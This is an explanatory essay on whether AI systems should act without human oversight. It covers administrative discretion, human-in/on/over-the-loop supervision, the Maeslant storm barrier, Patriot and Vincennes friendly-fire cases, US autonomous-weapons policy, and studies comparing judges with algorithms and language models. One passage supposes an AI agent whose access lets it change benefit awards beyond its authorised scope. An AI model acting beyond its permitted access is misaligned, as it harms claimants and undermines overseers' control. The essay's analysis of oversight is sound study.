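# Should AI systems be given discretion to act without human oversight?

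## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own discretion?

In public administration, discretion is the power to choose among actions that the rules permit. A police officer who stops a speeding driver may write a ticket or give a warning. A welfare official may accept or refuse an excuse for a missed deadline. Legislatures have long left such choices to people, but governments are now starting to hand some of them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in flood defence, air defence, benefits and permits. Sometimes the system detects a change, selects a response and carries it out before any person has looked.

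Supporters of giving AI systems discretion expect faster and more consistent decisions, on a scale no staff of officials could match. Critics fear that one faulty system will repeat its mistake in every similar case and that nobody will answer for the result. The dispute is easy to muddle because "acting on its own discretion" combines two ideas: the system has a real choice to make, and no person checks that choice before it takes effect. A speed camera linked to a computer that issues fines without human review meets only the second condition, because it has no choice to make.

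### Why the law leaves choices open

An imaginary housing benefit scheme sets a deadline of one month for applications and lets the authority excuse lateness "for good reason". A tenant applies three weeks late. She spent nine days of that month in hospital and then had to find someone to look after her son. The rule would allow one official to accept this and pay her from the day she moved in, and another to refuse because she still had three weeks to fill in a form.

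The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) likewise describes discretionary power as latitude to choose among "several legally admissible decisions". The glossary entry *Discretionary power (Administrative)*, by ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, adds the choice of whether to act at all. Under the Council of Europe's principles, an authority may use the power only for the purpose for which it was given, and may consider only the factors relevant to the case. It should apply its own guidelines consistently while still taking account of the particular circumstances. An official who turned the tenant down because he disliked her would be abusing the power.

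Lawyers disagree about whether deciding what "good reason" means is discretion in the strict sense. Some European legal systems distinguish discretion from the leeway an authority has when it interprets an undefined legal concept, though most do not, according to ACA-Europe. The distinction hardly matters to the tenant, because either way somebody has to settle a question that the text leaves open.

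The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave what is probably the best-known explanation of why a legislature would write so loose a phrase, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). General words have clear cases and doubtful ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" does not settle whether the rule covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature open texture, and he thought that better drafting could reduce it but never remove it. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. For example, legislators who banned cars to keep a park quiet never weighed that quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car.

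A legislature can fix the definition anyway. It then settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", as Hart put it, and the rule will apply to people its makers would have wanted to exempt. Firm rules work well where one fact nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing. Where the relevant facts vary too much, legislatures set a standard, such as a "fair" rate or "reasonable" care, and leave an agency, or individuals subject to court review, to work out what it requires.

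### From the official to the designer to the machine

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky studied officials who deal with the public directly and apply general rules to individual cases, such as police officers, teachers and welfare workers. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their routines and shortcuts add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature wrote. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, quotes his view that some of their discretion "cannot be eradicated".

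Hupe also distinguishes the freedom a rule-maker grants from how officials use it, and the two can differ widely. In 1969, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis defined discretion by the "effective limits" on an official's power. His definition, which researchers still often quote, therefore covers what an official can do unchecked as well as what the law allows.

Computers then moved the choice to other people. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed the Dutch student-grants office through the change. Its officials once knew many applicants personally and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They could also make arbitrary decisions. Girls could receive less than boys on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes, and the head of the department would conclude that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education.

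The office began to mechanise in the mid-1960s, at first only to store records and print letters. To automate each step, it had to standardise the one before. By the early 1980s, officers did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law spelled out the assessment in detail, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person examined a case only if the student objected. Later, students entered the data themselves, and the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

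Bovens and Zouridis called the end point a system-level bureaucracy, in which officials no longer handle individual cases. The designers, lawyers and IT staff who turn a statute into code still have discretion. They decide which definitions to use and what vague terms mean, and their decisions apply to everyone. In the student-grants system, they coded one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it.

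The two authors made this claim only about large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they left open whether the same would become true of teaching, nursing or policing. A law translates easily into a program if it has an if/then structure, but not if it merely lists the interests an official must weigh.

Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial discretion as a tool of governance*, introduced the term artificial discretion for cases in which AI augments or automates administrative discretion, exercising it alongside a public official or in the official's place. They analysed single tasks rather than whole jobs. Issuing a parking ticket requires little discretion, intervening in a domestic dispute requires a good deal, and designing a policy is almost entirely discretionary. They compared AI with an unaided official doing the same task, which is a fairer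 test than comparing it with a perfect decision. They expected AI to do well at tasks that require little discretion, but admitted that nobody knew how much discretion a task had to require before a human official would be more effective.

It is less clear than the Dutch story suggests that officials lose discretion in the process. Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) compared health-insurance auditing with policing and found no uniform effect, although AI could speed the move to system-level bureaucracy even in organisations that had resisted it. Goldsmith and Yang (2024), in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, call Bovens and Zouridis's worry understandable but imprecise, since an official with better information may have more room to solve a problem. This is a good reply when the software advises an official, but it has much less force when the software closes the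 case.

### Judgment and supervision are separate scales

An AI system has discretion when the rules leave more than one outcome open and nobody has decided beforehand which outcome that kind of case should get. Rule-based automation has none, because it applies fixed conditions written in advance. Supervision is a person's opportunity to stop or change what the system does. A government can increase or reduce either discretion or supervision without changing the other.

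The Dutch grants office of the early 1980s used a fixed rule with human supervision. A computer applied the criteria, and an officer pressed a button to accept the result. Dutch speeding fines after 1990 also followed a fixed rule, but without supervision. A camera photographed the number plate, police staff entered the data, and a computer at the collection agency issued and sent the fine without human intervention. Under the old system, a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law did not permit this, and a person looked at the case only if the driver appealed.

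A well-known American example of judgment under supervision is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, described in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026). The tool scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and county staff see the score and decide whether to investigate. Its statistical model derives its weights from past child-welfare records, so no legislator wrote down what should give a family a particular score. The tool's judgment is limited to a single number, but it involves more than applying a written rule.

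New York City's MyCity chatbot exercised judgment without supervision when it answered business owners' questions about local regulations, because no official read the answers before the owners did. Among other errors, it suggested that employers could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. The chatbot is an imperfect example of an AI system acting on its own discretion, because it gave advice and made no binding decisions. The error about tips was also not an exercise of discretion, since the chatbot misread the law rather than choosing among lawful options.

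Many systems fall between these corners. Rystrøm and colleagues note that several American states use benefits software that applies hand-coded rules, and that caseworkers often review a sample of the outputs before they become final. The late application for housing benefit shows what each corner would mean for one person.

| | An official checks the case first | No official checks the case first |
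|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The software refuses every late application unless the form shows at least 14 days in hospital. An official confirms the refusal. | The software applies the same 14-day condition and sends the refusal itself. |
| Judgment | An AI system reads the tenant's letter and proposes to accept her reason. An official decides. | The AI system accepts or refuses her reason, and the payment or the refusal follows at once. |

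The tenant, who spent nine days in hospital, loses under the fixed rule whether or not an official reviews her case. The official can correct errors on a form, but can't otherwise help her unless the scheme allows exceptions to the list. Whoever chose 14 days did exercise discretion over her case, perhaps years earlier and without considering a parent in her position. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses so that citizens in such cases could point to circumstances the algorithm leaves out.

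### In, on and over the loop

Forms of supervision differ in when a person checks the system's work and what they check. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. An official reads the tenant's letter and the system's proposal, and the tenant receives nothing, not even a refusal, until the official has signed. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends such approval for sensitive actions, including payments and entitlements, which would cover housing benefit.

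With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A supervisor following the decisions on a screen as they go out might notice fifty refusals in ten minutes and pause the system, but she probably wouldn't read the letter about the nine days in hospital.

A human over the loop is less involved in individual decisions, and instead sets the system's objectives and limits and reviews its results in aggregate. The managers of the scheme might instruct the system never to excuse a delay of more than six months, then compare the share of excuses it accepts in different districts each quarter. The tenant's case is only one of many in that comparison, so if the system treats her badly and everyone else well, the managers will see nothing wrong in the figures.

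After-the-fact review examines individual decisions once they have taken effect, through appeal, audit or sampling. In the tenant's case, an official reads her letter for the first time when she appeals. A government can combine such review with any of the other arrangements. The Digital Transformation Agency also uses the label "human out of the loop" for periodic audits and sampling after the action, which overlaps with both aggregate oversight and after-the-fact review. A late check protects people less when the authority can no longer undo the harm. The authority can pay arrears, but a successful appeal does not give the tenant back her flat if the landlord has already evicted her.

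All these labels describe who may intervene, but they are little guide to how carefully anyone checks. The Dutch officers with their button, for example, were formally responsible for every grant they approved, whether or not they had checked it carefully.

### What language-model agents changed

A hand-coded program cannot apply the phrase "good reason" until a designer replaces it with specific conditions. A statistical scoring model can weigh factors against one another, but only for the question its developers trained it on. A large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply, needs neither a list of conditions nor training on the particular question. It can take the tenant's letter and the statute as written, interpret one in light of the other, and give reasons for its interpretation. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that such explanations do not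 necessarily reflect the actual basis of the output, so the reasons call for some caution.

An authority can still narrow the model's judgment by adding instructions. If one said that a week in hospital always counts as good reason, the tenant would win. Each such instruction moves the system back towards the fixed rule, and Hart's difficulty returns in any case the authority did not foresee.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Given the tenant's file, an agent could ask the hospital for her admission dates, compare them with the deadline, decide that her reason is good, enter the award, order the back payment and write to her. Only one of these steps, deciding that the reason is good, is in the statute. The others also involve choices, such as how much evidence to request, how long to wait for the hospital,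 and whether to search the tenant's other records. Older software made no such choices, and an official who reviewed only the final letter would see few of the agent's choices.

Rystrøm and colleagues therefore argue that the thing to govern is now a process that unfolds over time, rather than the correctness of a single output, and that people need the means to monitor, constrain and interrupt that process while it runs. They describe agents in public administration as still at an early stage. Their example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that began with hand-coded rules. Its developers are adding a language model so that it can query the state's databases on its own initiative, and they hope it will one day coordinate the agents of different government agencies.

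For an AI agent, Davis's "effective limits" depend on its passwords and access rights. These may allow more than its authorised scope, meaning the actions, data and systems that its operators have permitted it to use. An agent that can write to the whole payments database can change any tenant's award, including those that nobody asked it to touch.

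## When is a human too slow or too unreliable to decide?

Slowness and unreliability are separate reasons for giving a decision to a machine. A housing office can usually wait a day for somebody to read a tenant's letter, but a storm surge or an incoming missile allows less time. People also make wrong decisions when they have all the time they need. Human unreliability was the Dutch state's main reason for automating the decision when it built the Maeslant storm surge barrier.

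### A barrier that closes itself

The barrier has two floating gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high, near the mouth of the shipping channel that links Rotterdam to the North Sea. In normal weather the gates rest in docks on either bank and ships pass freely. A closure costs the port millions of euros, according to CGI, which built the decision software. Leaving the gates open in a severe storm could flood a region of about two million people.

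CGI says that a human fails once in every 1,000 decisions, whereas the barrier's safety target allowed a wrong decision to stay open only once in 100,000. The ministry responsible concluded that a computer would be safer. Both figures come from CGI, the contractor, which calls the human error rate scientifically proven but cites no study. A single rate is also unlikely to fit both a tired operator alone at night and a team of hydrologists with hours to confer. But *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025) confirms the motive, reporting that the builders chose a completely automatic closure procedure to avoid failures from human error.

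The decision software, called BOS after its Dutch initials, collects readings from weather stations and buoys. Every ten minutes it forecasts the water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht. The barrier closes if the forecast is more than 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that runs the barrier. Both heights are measured from the Dutch reference level, roughly mean sea level.

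Once a forecast passes either limit, BOS starts the preparations and calculates when to close the gates. If the Rhine is carrying more than 6,000 cubic metres of water a second, BOS waits for the tide to turn, so that the river does not endanger the dikes behind the gates. Otherwise it can close them when the sea passes two metres. BOS then sends commands to another program, BesW, which floods the docks and opens their doors. Motor units push the gates into the channel, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom within two hours.

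Nobody has to approve these steps, but whenever the agency expects flooding, a team monitors the process and can take over by hand. The system therefore has a human on the loop.

The barrier went 26 years before it first closed on its own decision, during Storm Pia on 21 December 2023. The gates shut just after 22.00, MacErlean (2024) reported in *World's largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm*. Every earlier closure was either a trial or an intervention by the operator, according to Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman in *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, including the one during a storm in November 2007 that some accounts count as the first. The successful closure in 2023 is weak evidence of reliability, because a barrier that failed one time in ten would probably have closed that night too.

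### How often the whole barrier fails

CGI's figure of one in 100,000 covers only the decision. Protecting Rotterdam also depends on the pumps, doors, valves and control programs that carry it out. The design allowed the barrier as a whole to fail once in 1,000 required closures. Experts inside Rijkswaterstaat soon doubted that it met this target, and a new analysis in 2003 put the failure rate at about one in ten.

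Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. The original assessment had assigned a single failure probability to all the software. The new one assigned a probability to each software task, and even the lowest of these was higher than the original figure for all the software. The designers had also assumed a high-standard safety organisation that Rijkswaterstaat had not set up.

The agency concluded that it could not reach one in 1,000. It adopted a limit of one in 100 instead, after calculating that this would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) lists one in 100 as the barrier's current legal limit.

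To meet even the relaxed limit, the agency had to rely on people again. It formalised the repair of faults by staff during a closure and began to plan maintenance according to risk. Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure*, explains how analysts account for these repairs. They first identify the combinations of faults that would stop the gates from closing, then lower the estimated probability of each combination for which staff have a suitable emergency procedure.

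Before that reduction, Waasdorp's thesis gives the chance that the barrier will fail to close as 7% in one passage and 70% in another. Both are far above the legal limit of 1%, so by these figures the automatic barrier meets its standard only with human help. Nobody has checked the staff's assumed success rates against their actual performance. Three of the four experts Waasdorp consulted expected human decisions to increase the risk, and the fourth thought they might reduce it.

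The software that steers the dock doors was the weakest point in the calculation, weaker than the forecast or the decision to close, although the estimate for it came from an outdated method. Beers, Booy and colleagues found a different kind of fault when they translated the design of BesW into a mathematical model (*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, 2025). If some pumps broke down, the design allowed more of the others to run at once than the electricity supply could support. Earlier researchers had also found discrepancies between part of the BOS code and its specification.

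According to Mooyaart, the regular assessments have often put the barrier's chance of failure above the one-in-100 limit. Rijkswaterstaat's own reliability experts say the analysis omits important ways the barrier could fail.

### Weighing error against delay

The argument for letting a machine act alone comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Acting alone is better when:

**machine error rate × loss < human error rate × loss + cost of waiting**

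The loss is the damage a wrong decision causes, and the harm from waiting is the extra damage that occurs while a person decides.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flood would cost €10 billion. With CGI's error rates, the expected loss per storm is €100,000 if the computer decides and €10 million if a person does. Waiting for a person to decide probably adds little to the loss, because the forecast gives enough warning to prepare and carry out the closure. Even if waiting adds nothing, the expected loss is lower with the computer, whatever a flood would cost, because its assumed error rate is lower. The case for automating the barrier therefore depends almost entirely on human unreliability.

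The advantage shrinks when the calculation includes the rest of the barrier. The table uses CGI's error rates for the decision and assumes that decision errors and equipment failures occur independently.

| How often the equipment fails | Chance of non-closure if a person decides | Chance of non-closure if the computer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10% | 0.001% |
| Once in 100 closures | 1.10% | 1.00% |
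| Once in 10 closures | 10.09% | 10.00% |

The computer cuts the risk by 99% if the equipment is perfect, but by only about 9% if the equipment fails once in 100 closures. In this example, if human repairs bring the chance that the barrier fails to close down from 7%, the lower of Waasdorp's figures, to the legal limit of 1%, they remove six percentage points of risk. That is about 60 times as much as having the computer decide instead of people. The best arrangement at the barrier may well be for the computer to decide and people to stand by to fix failures, an option the formula doesn't include.

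The formula also includes only one kind of error, but the barrier can fail in at least two ways, by staying open in a storm or by closing needlessly. A computer that closed the gates at every strong wind would never leave them open in a storm, but it would ruin the port. Somebody has to decide how many needless closures to accept to avoid one flood, and that number can't be worked out from the error rates.

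The rates also vary. Bakker (2026) points out that the weather that brings a storm tide may also make the barrier less likely to close. People may make worse decisions in a crisis than in an exercise.

The rates are almost impossible to check against experience. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) estimates that the barrier has to close about once in ten years. At that pace, 100,000 closures would take a million years. CGI concedes that tests could not prove the reliability it needed, because they would take at least 2,000 years. It relied instead on strict development methods, including code inspections and systematic analysis of possible faults. These methods give good grounds for confidence, but the 2003 analysis shows how much a careful estimate can change when somebody questions its assumptions.

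Finally, the barrier has almost no discretion. BOS has to forecast the water level, which is difficult, but once it has a forecast, a written rule determines whether the barrier closes. A fixed threshold for river flow determines which of the two closing procedures it uses. The people who set the closing level made the real choice when they weighed the safety of the city against the traffic of its port, and their successors can revisit it. Rijkswaterstaat's *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* examined whether closing at 2.80 metres would compensate for the barrier's poor reliability. The barrier is good evidence that a machine can carry out such a choice without asking permission, but much weaker evidence about whether a machine should make the choice.

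### Seconds to tell friend from enemy

In air defence, waiting can do as much damage as a wrong decision. If a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it arrives in about 83 seconds. In that time the crew must notice it, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and fire early enough for an interceptor to reach it. If several missiles arrive together, the crew has less time for each.

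When waiting for a human causes failures, a machine can be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes. For example, if an operator misjudged 1% of incoming missiles and waiting for the operator let another 5% through, the operator would fail against about 6% of them. A computer that acted in time but misjudged 3% would do better.

The American Patriot system, which fires interceptors from the ground, shows the strength and limits of this argument. In automatic mode it can fire at whatever its computer classifies as a threat, while in semi-automatic mode an operator gives the order. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. In *Patriot System Performance* (2005), the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight confirmed successes and one probable success. Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing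 all three men aboard.

On 23 March, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, traced the deaths of the two crew members to several causes. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew also could not see the wider air traffic because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

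The crew made the decision to fire, with about a minute to do so. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they accepted its classification, an example of automation bias. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The formula counts only the harm from delay, so it leaves out the better information that waiting would have brought here.

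On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer had ordered the launchers made ready but had not ordered them to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. In Scharre's account, the officer was supervising the system but did not realise that her order would launch the missiles.

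The Defense Science Board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while around 60 Patriot units monitored the sky, which gave the units millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a rate of one mistake per million observations would produce three mistakes in three million observations. The Maeslant barrier makes its critical decision about once a decade, so a system that classifies aircraft all day needs a far lower error rate than the barrier to be equally safe over a whole war.

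The board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for this war. It suited defence against heavy missile attack, but the Iraqis fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The right level of supervision for the same system therefore depended on how many missiles and friendly aircraft were in the air. The board recommended more involvement and control by operators.

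People are not necessarily safer than automated systems at deciding when to fire. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser *USS Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the climbing airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

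The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The investigators suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had led the men to distort what their instruments showed.

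The computer misclassified the Tornado in 2003, and the crew misread accurate data in 1988, so always deferring to either the machine or the operator would not have prevented both disasters. In each case, the people involved had too little time and outside information to check their first impression. Automation can save time, but it cannot supply a working identification signal or a missing radio link. Better communications might have saved the Tornado regardless of whether a person or the computer had the authority to fire.

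### What American weapons policy allows

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The 2023 text requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop.

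What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, period and type of target, and then let the system pick individual targets. So the directive's standard is open-ended, of the kind Hart described.

The directive is more specific about testing. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request instructions from an operator. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military uses them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

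Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from the senior review when they select and engage objects, but not people, to defend a staffed base or crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for the usual decisions, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than a crew could handle one by one. The exemption would cover the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that defends ships against missiles at close range.

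The operator must still be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. The directive thus accepts a human on the loop where a human in the loop would be too slow. The limits on the exemption also reduce the harm a mistake can do, since the weapon guards one place against incoming objects and does not search for people. But those objects may include crewed aircraft, like the two lost in 2003.

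In February 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, raised the question of who should decide when a system is ready. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that select and engage targets without any human involvement.

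In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said on the same day that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a supplier setting conditions on lawful military operations. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

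The two sides' public positions on the weapons themselves were closer than the quarrel suggests. Amodei's argument was about the machine's error rate, and better test results could in principle answer it. The Pentagon's was about who has the authority to judge, so neither argument defeats the other. An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces fight, and a company has no such mandate. But the company may know more than its customer about how its model fails, and a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive offers less assurance than a statute would.

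These models also differ technically from the weapons that the directive exempts. Phalanx tracks fast objects close to a ship and applies criteria its designers wrote for that purpose. A general-purpose language model can interpret far more varied information, which would give it much more room for judgment and make its errors harder to test for. A good record in missile defence would therefore not show that such a model could safely choose targets in a city.

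### Defending computer networks

Governments have gone furthest with automatic action in cyber defence, where people rarely notice it. Mail systems quarantine messages containing known malware, and firewalls drop traffic from blocked addresses. Login systems lock an account after repeated wrong passwords. Security software can stop a suspicious program or disconnect an infected laptop from the network. Since 2017, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run a service that stops public-sector computers from connecting to known malicious websites.

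A human can be too slow to decide when an attack spreads within minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes a self-copying program that doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds in its early phase and reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An official who took fifteen minutes to approve a block would have approved it too late. There can also be too many decisions for people to make, since no security team could read every message or inspect every connection.

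Mistakes are also usually easy to undo. If the software wrongly quarantines an email or locks out an employee, a technician can reverse the action in minutes, so even a fairly high rate of false alarms may be tolerable. Many of these tools apply fixed rules, as the barrier does. Others score how unusual a program's behaviour looks, which involves more judgment, but people have normally decided in advance what the software may do at each score.

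There is more reason to ask a human first when the defensive action could do serious harm. Cutting off a hospital's records system could endanger patients, for example, while cutting off one laptop inconveniences one person. A small mistake can also do great damage when it reaches many computers at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Automatic retaliation against an attacker's computers would be riskier still, because the target might belong to an innocent third party. Two fast systems could also keep retaliating against each other before anyone intervened, much as trading programs reacted to each other in the flash crash of 2010.

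## Do machines judge individual cases better than officials?

Most decisions about individuals can wait a day or a week, so the argument for letting AI make them is more about quality than speed. Human officials are inconsistent and get tired, and some are prejudiced. But they are hard to compare with machines because a discretionary decision often has no agreed right answer. Researchers have had to use indirect measures, such as whether adjudicators agree with one another or whether a defendant released on bail returns to court.

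### How much officials differ

Some of the largest differences between officials' decisions appear in American asylum courts. TRAC (2025), a research organisation that compiles US government records, found that over the six years to August 2025, one immigration judge in the San Francisco court granted asylum in 97.1% of cases and another in 4.8%. TRAC also found a wide gap in New York in 2007, when judges' denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%.

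If a court assigns cases at random and each judge hears enough of them, every judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* compares this to a drug trial in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Differences between judges in the same court must then come from something other than the merits of the claims. But TRAC notes that some judges hear different types of case or more detained applicants, and that nationality and legal representation also seem to affect the outcome. These factors probably explain part of the 92-point gap in San Francisco, but they are very unlikely to explain all of it.

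The evidence that tiredness affects officials' decisions is weaker than its fame suggests. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole boards. Favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end, then recovered after a meal break. Critics soon replied that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who lose more often, tended to be heard at the end of a session.

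The asylum figures show that an applicant's fate depends partly on luck, but they don't show which judge is right. A machine that copied the San Francisco judge with the 4.8% grant rate would be consistent, but if that judge is too harsh, the machine would be too harsh on every applicant.

### Two bail studies

Bail allows a better test, because we can check whether a released defendant returned to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a statistical model to predict who would miss a court date, the risk judges had to consider under state law. Then they simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

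Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, so when the model would release someone the judge jailed, the records contain no outcome to check. The researchers could not simply assume that jailed defendants resembled released ones with similar files, because a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that the file left out.

The researchers partly solved this problem by using the differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 80, and both see a similar mix of cases. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and use the model to pick ten of them to jail. That leaves 80 people free, as many as under the strict judge, and the researchers can count how many in each group missed court. They know these outcomes because a judge released everyone in both groups.

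Their headline estimates required an assumption about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which they tested in several ways. On these estimates, the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites the work as evidence that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges. But the work only simulated the model's decisions, which were not used to jail or release anyone.

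*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a signed promise to return. Because random assignment made the two groups alike, the researchers could estimate how the score changed the judge's accuracy without knowing what each detained person would have done if released. They could calculate only a range for the accuracy of the score alone.

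The score did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. Following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own, and would have tended to impose unnecessary cash bail on non-white defendants more often than on white ones. A language model tested in place of the judge also did worse than the judge.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different tools with different judges. Kleinberg and colleagues built their model from a large number of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment is a simple national points scale. The studies therefore don't settle whether algorithms generally outperform judges, and current language models are very different from both tools.

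### Do language models follow rules too rigidly?

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked.

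Law students had taken the same test and, like GPT-4o, followed precedent. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner described another experiment, on the rules that determine which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the models made no mistakes in applying the rules. Posner was not sure that this counted in the models' favour and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

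*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide according to justice, while people tended to balance the two. Asking the models to predict what a judge would decide made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. The models' answers also varied much less than people's.

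Newer models may have narrowed this gap. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on half of them. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's judgment and two bad alternatives. One alternative applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and the other relied on legal grounds that the case did not support. The researchers then checked which of the three a model's decision most resembled.

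GPT-5.6's decision was closest to the real judgment in 94% of the 128 test cases, and it gave exactly the same sentence in 85%. In seven of the eight cases it missed, its decision resembled the rigid alternative. Three other commercial models came closest to the real judgment in 84% to 91% of cases. The three smaller models that anyone can download scored between 34% and 66%, and erred more often by relying on unsupported grounds.

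These scores are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The models received the candidate statutes and comparable precedents along with the evidence. The cases came from publicly released recordings, so some may have been in the models' training data, even though the researchers changed the names. Above all, the test treats the court's judgment as correct, so a score of 94% means that the model usually agrees with judges. Such agreement would mean much less in a court like San Francisco's, where the result depends so heavily on which judge hears the case.

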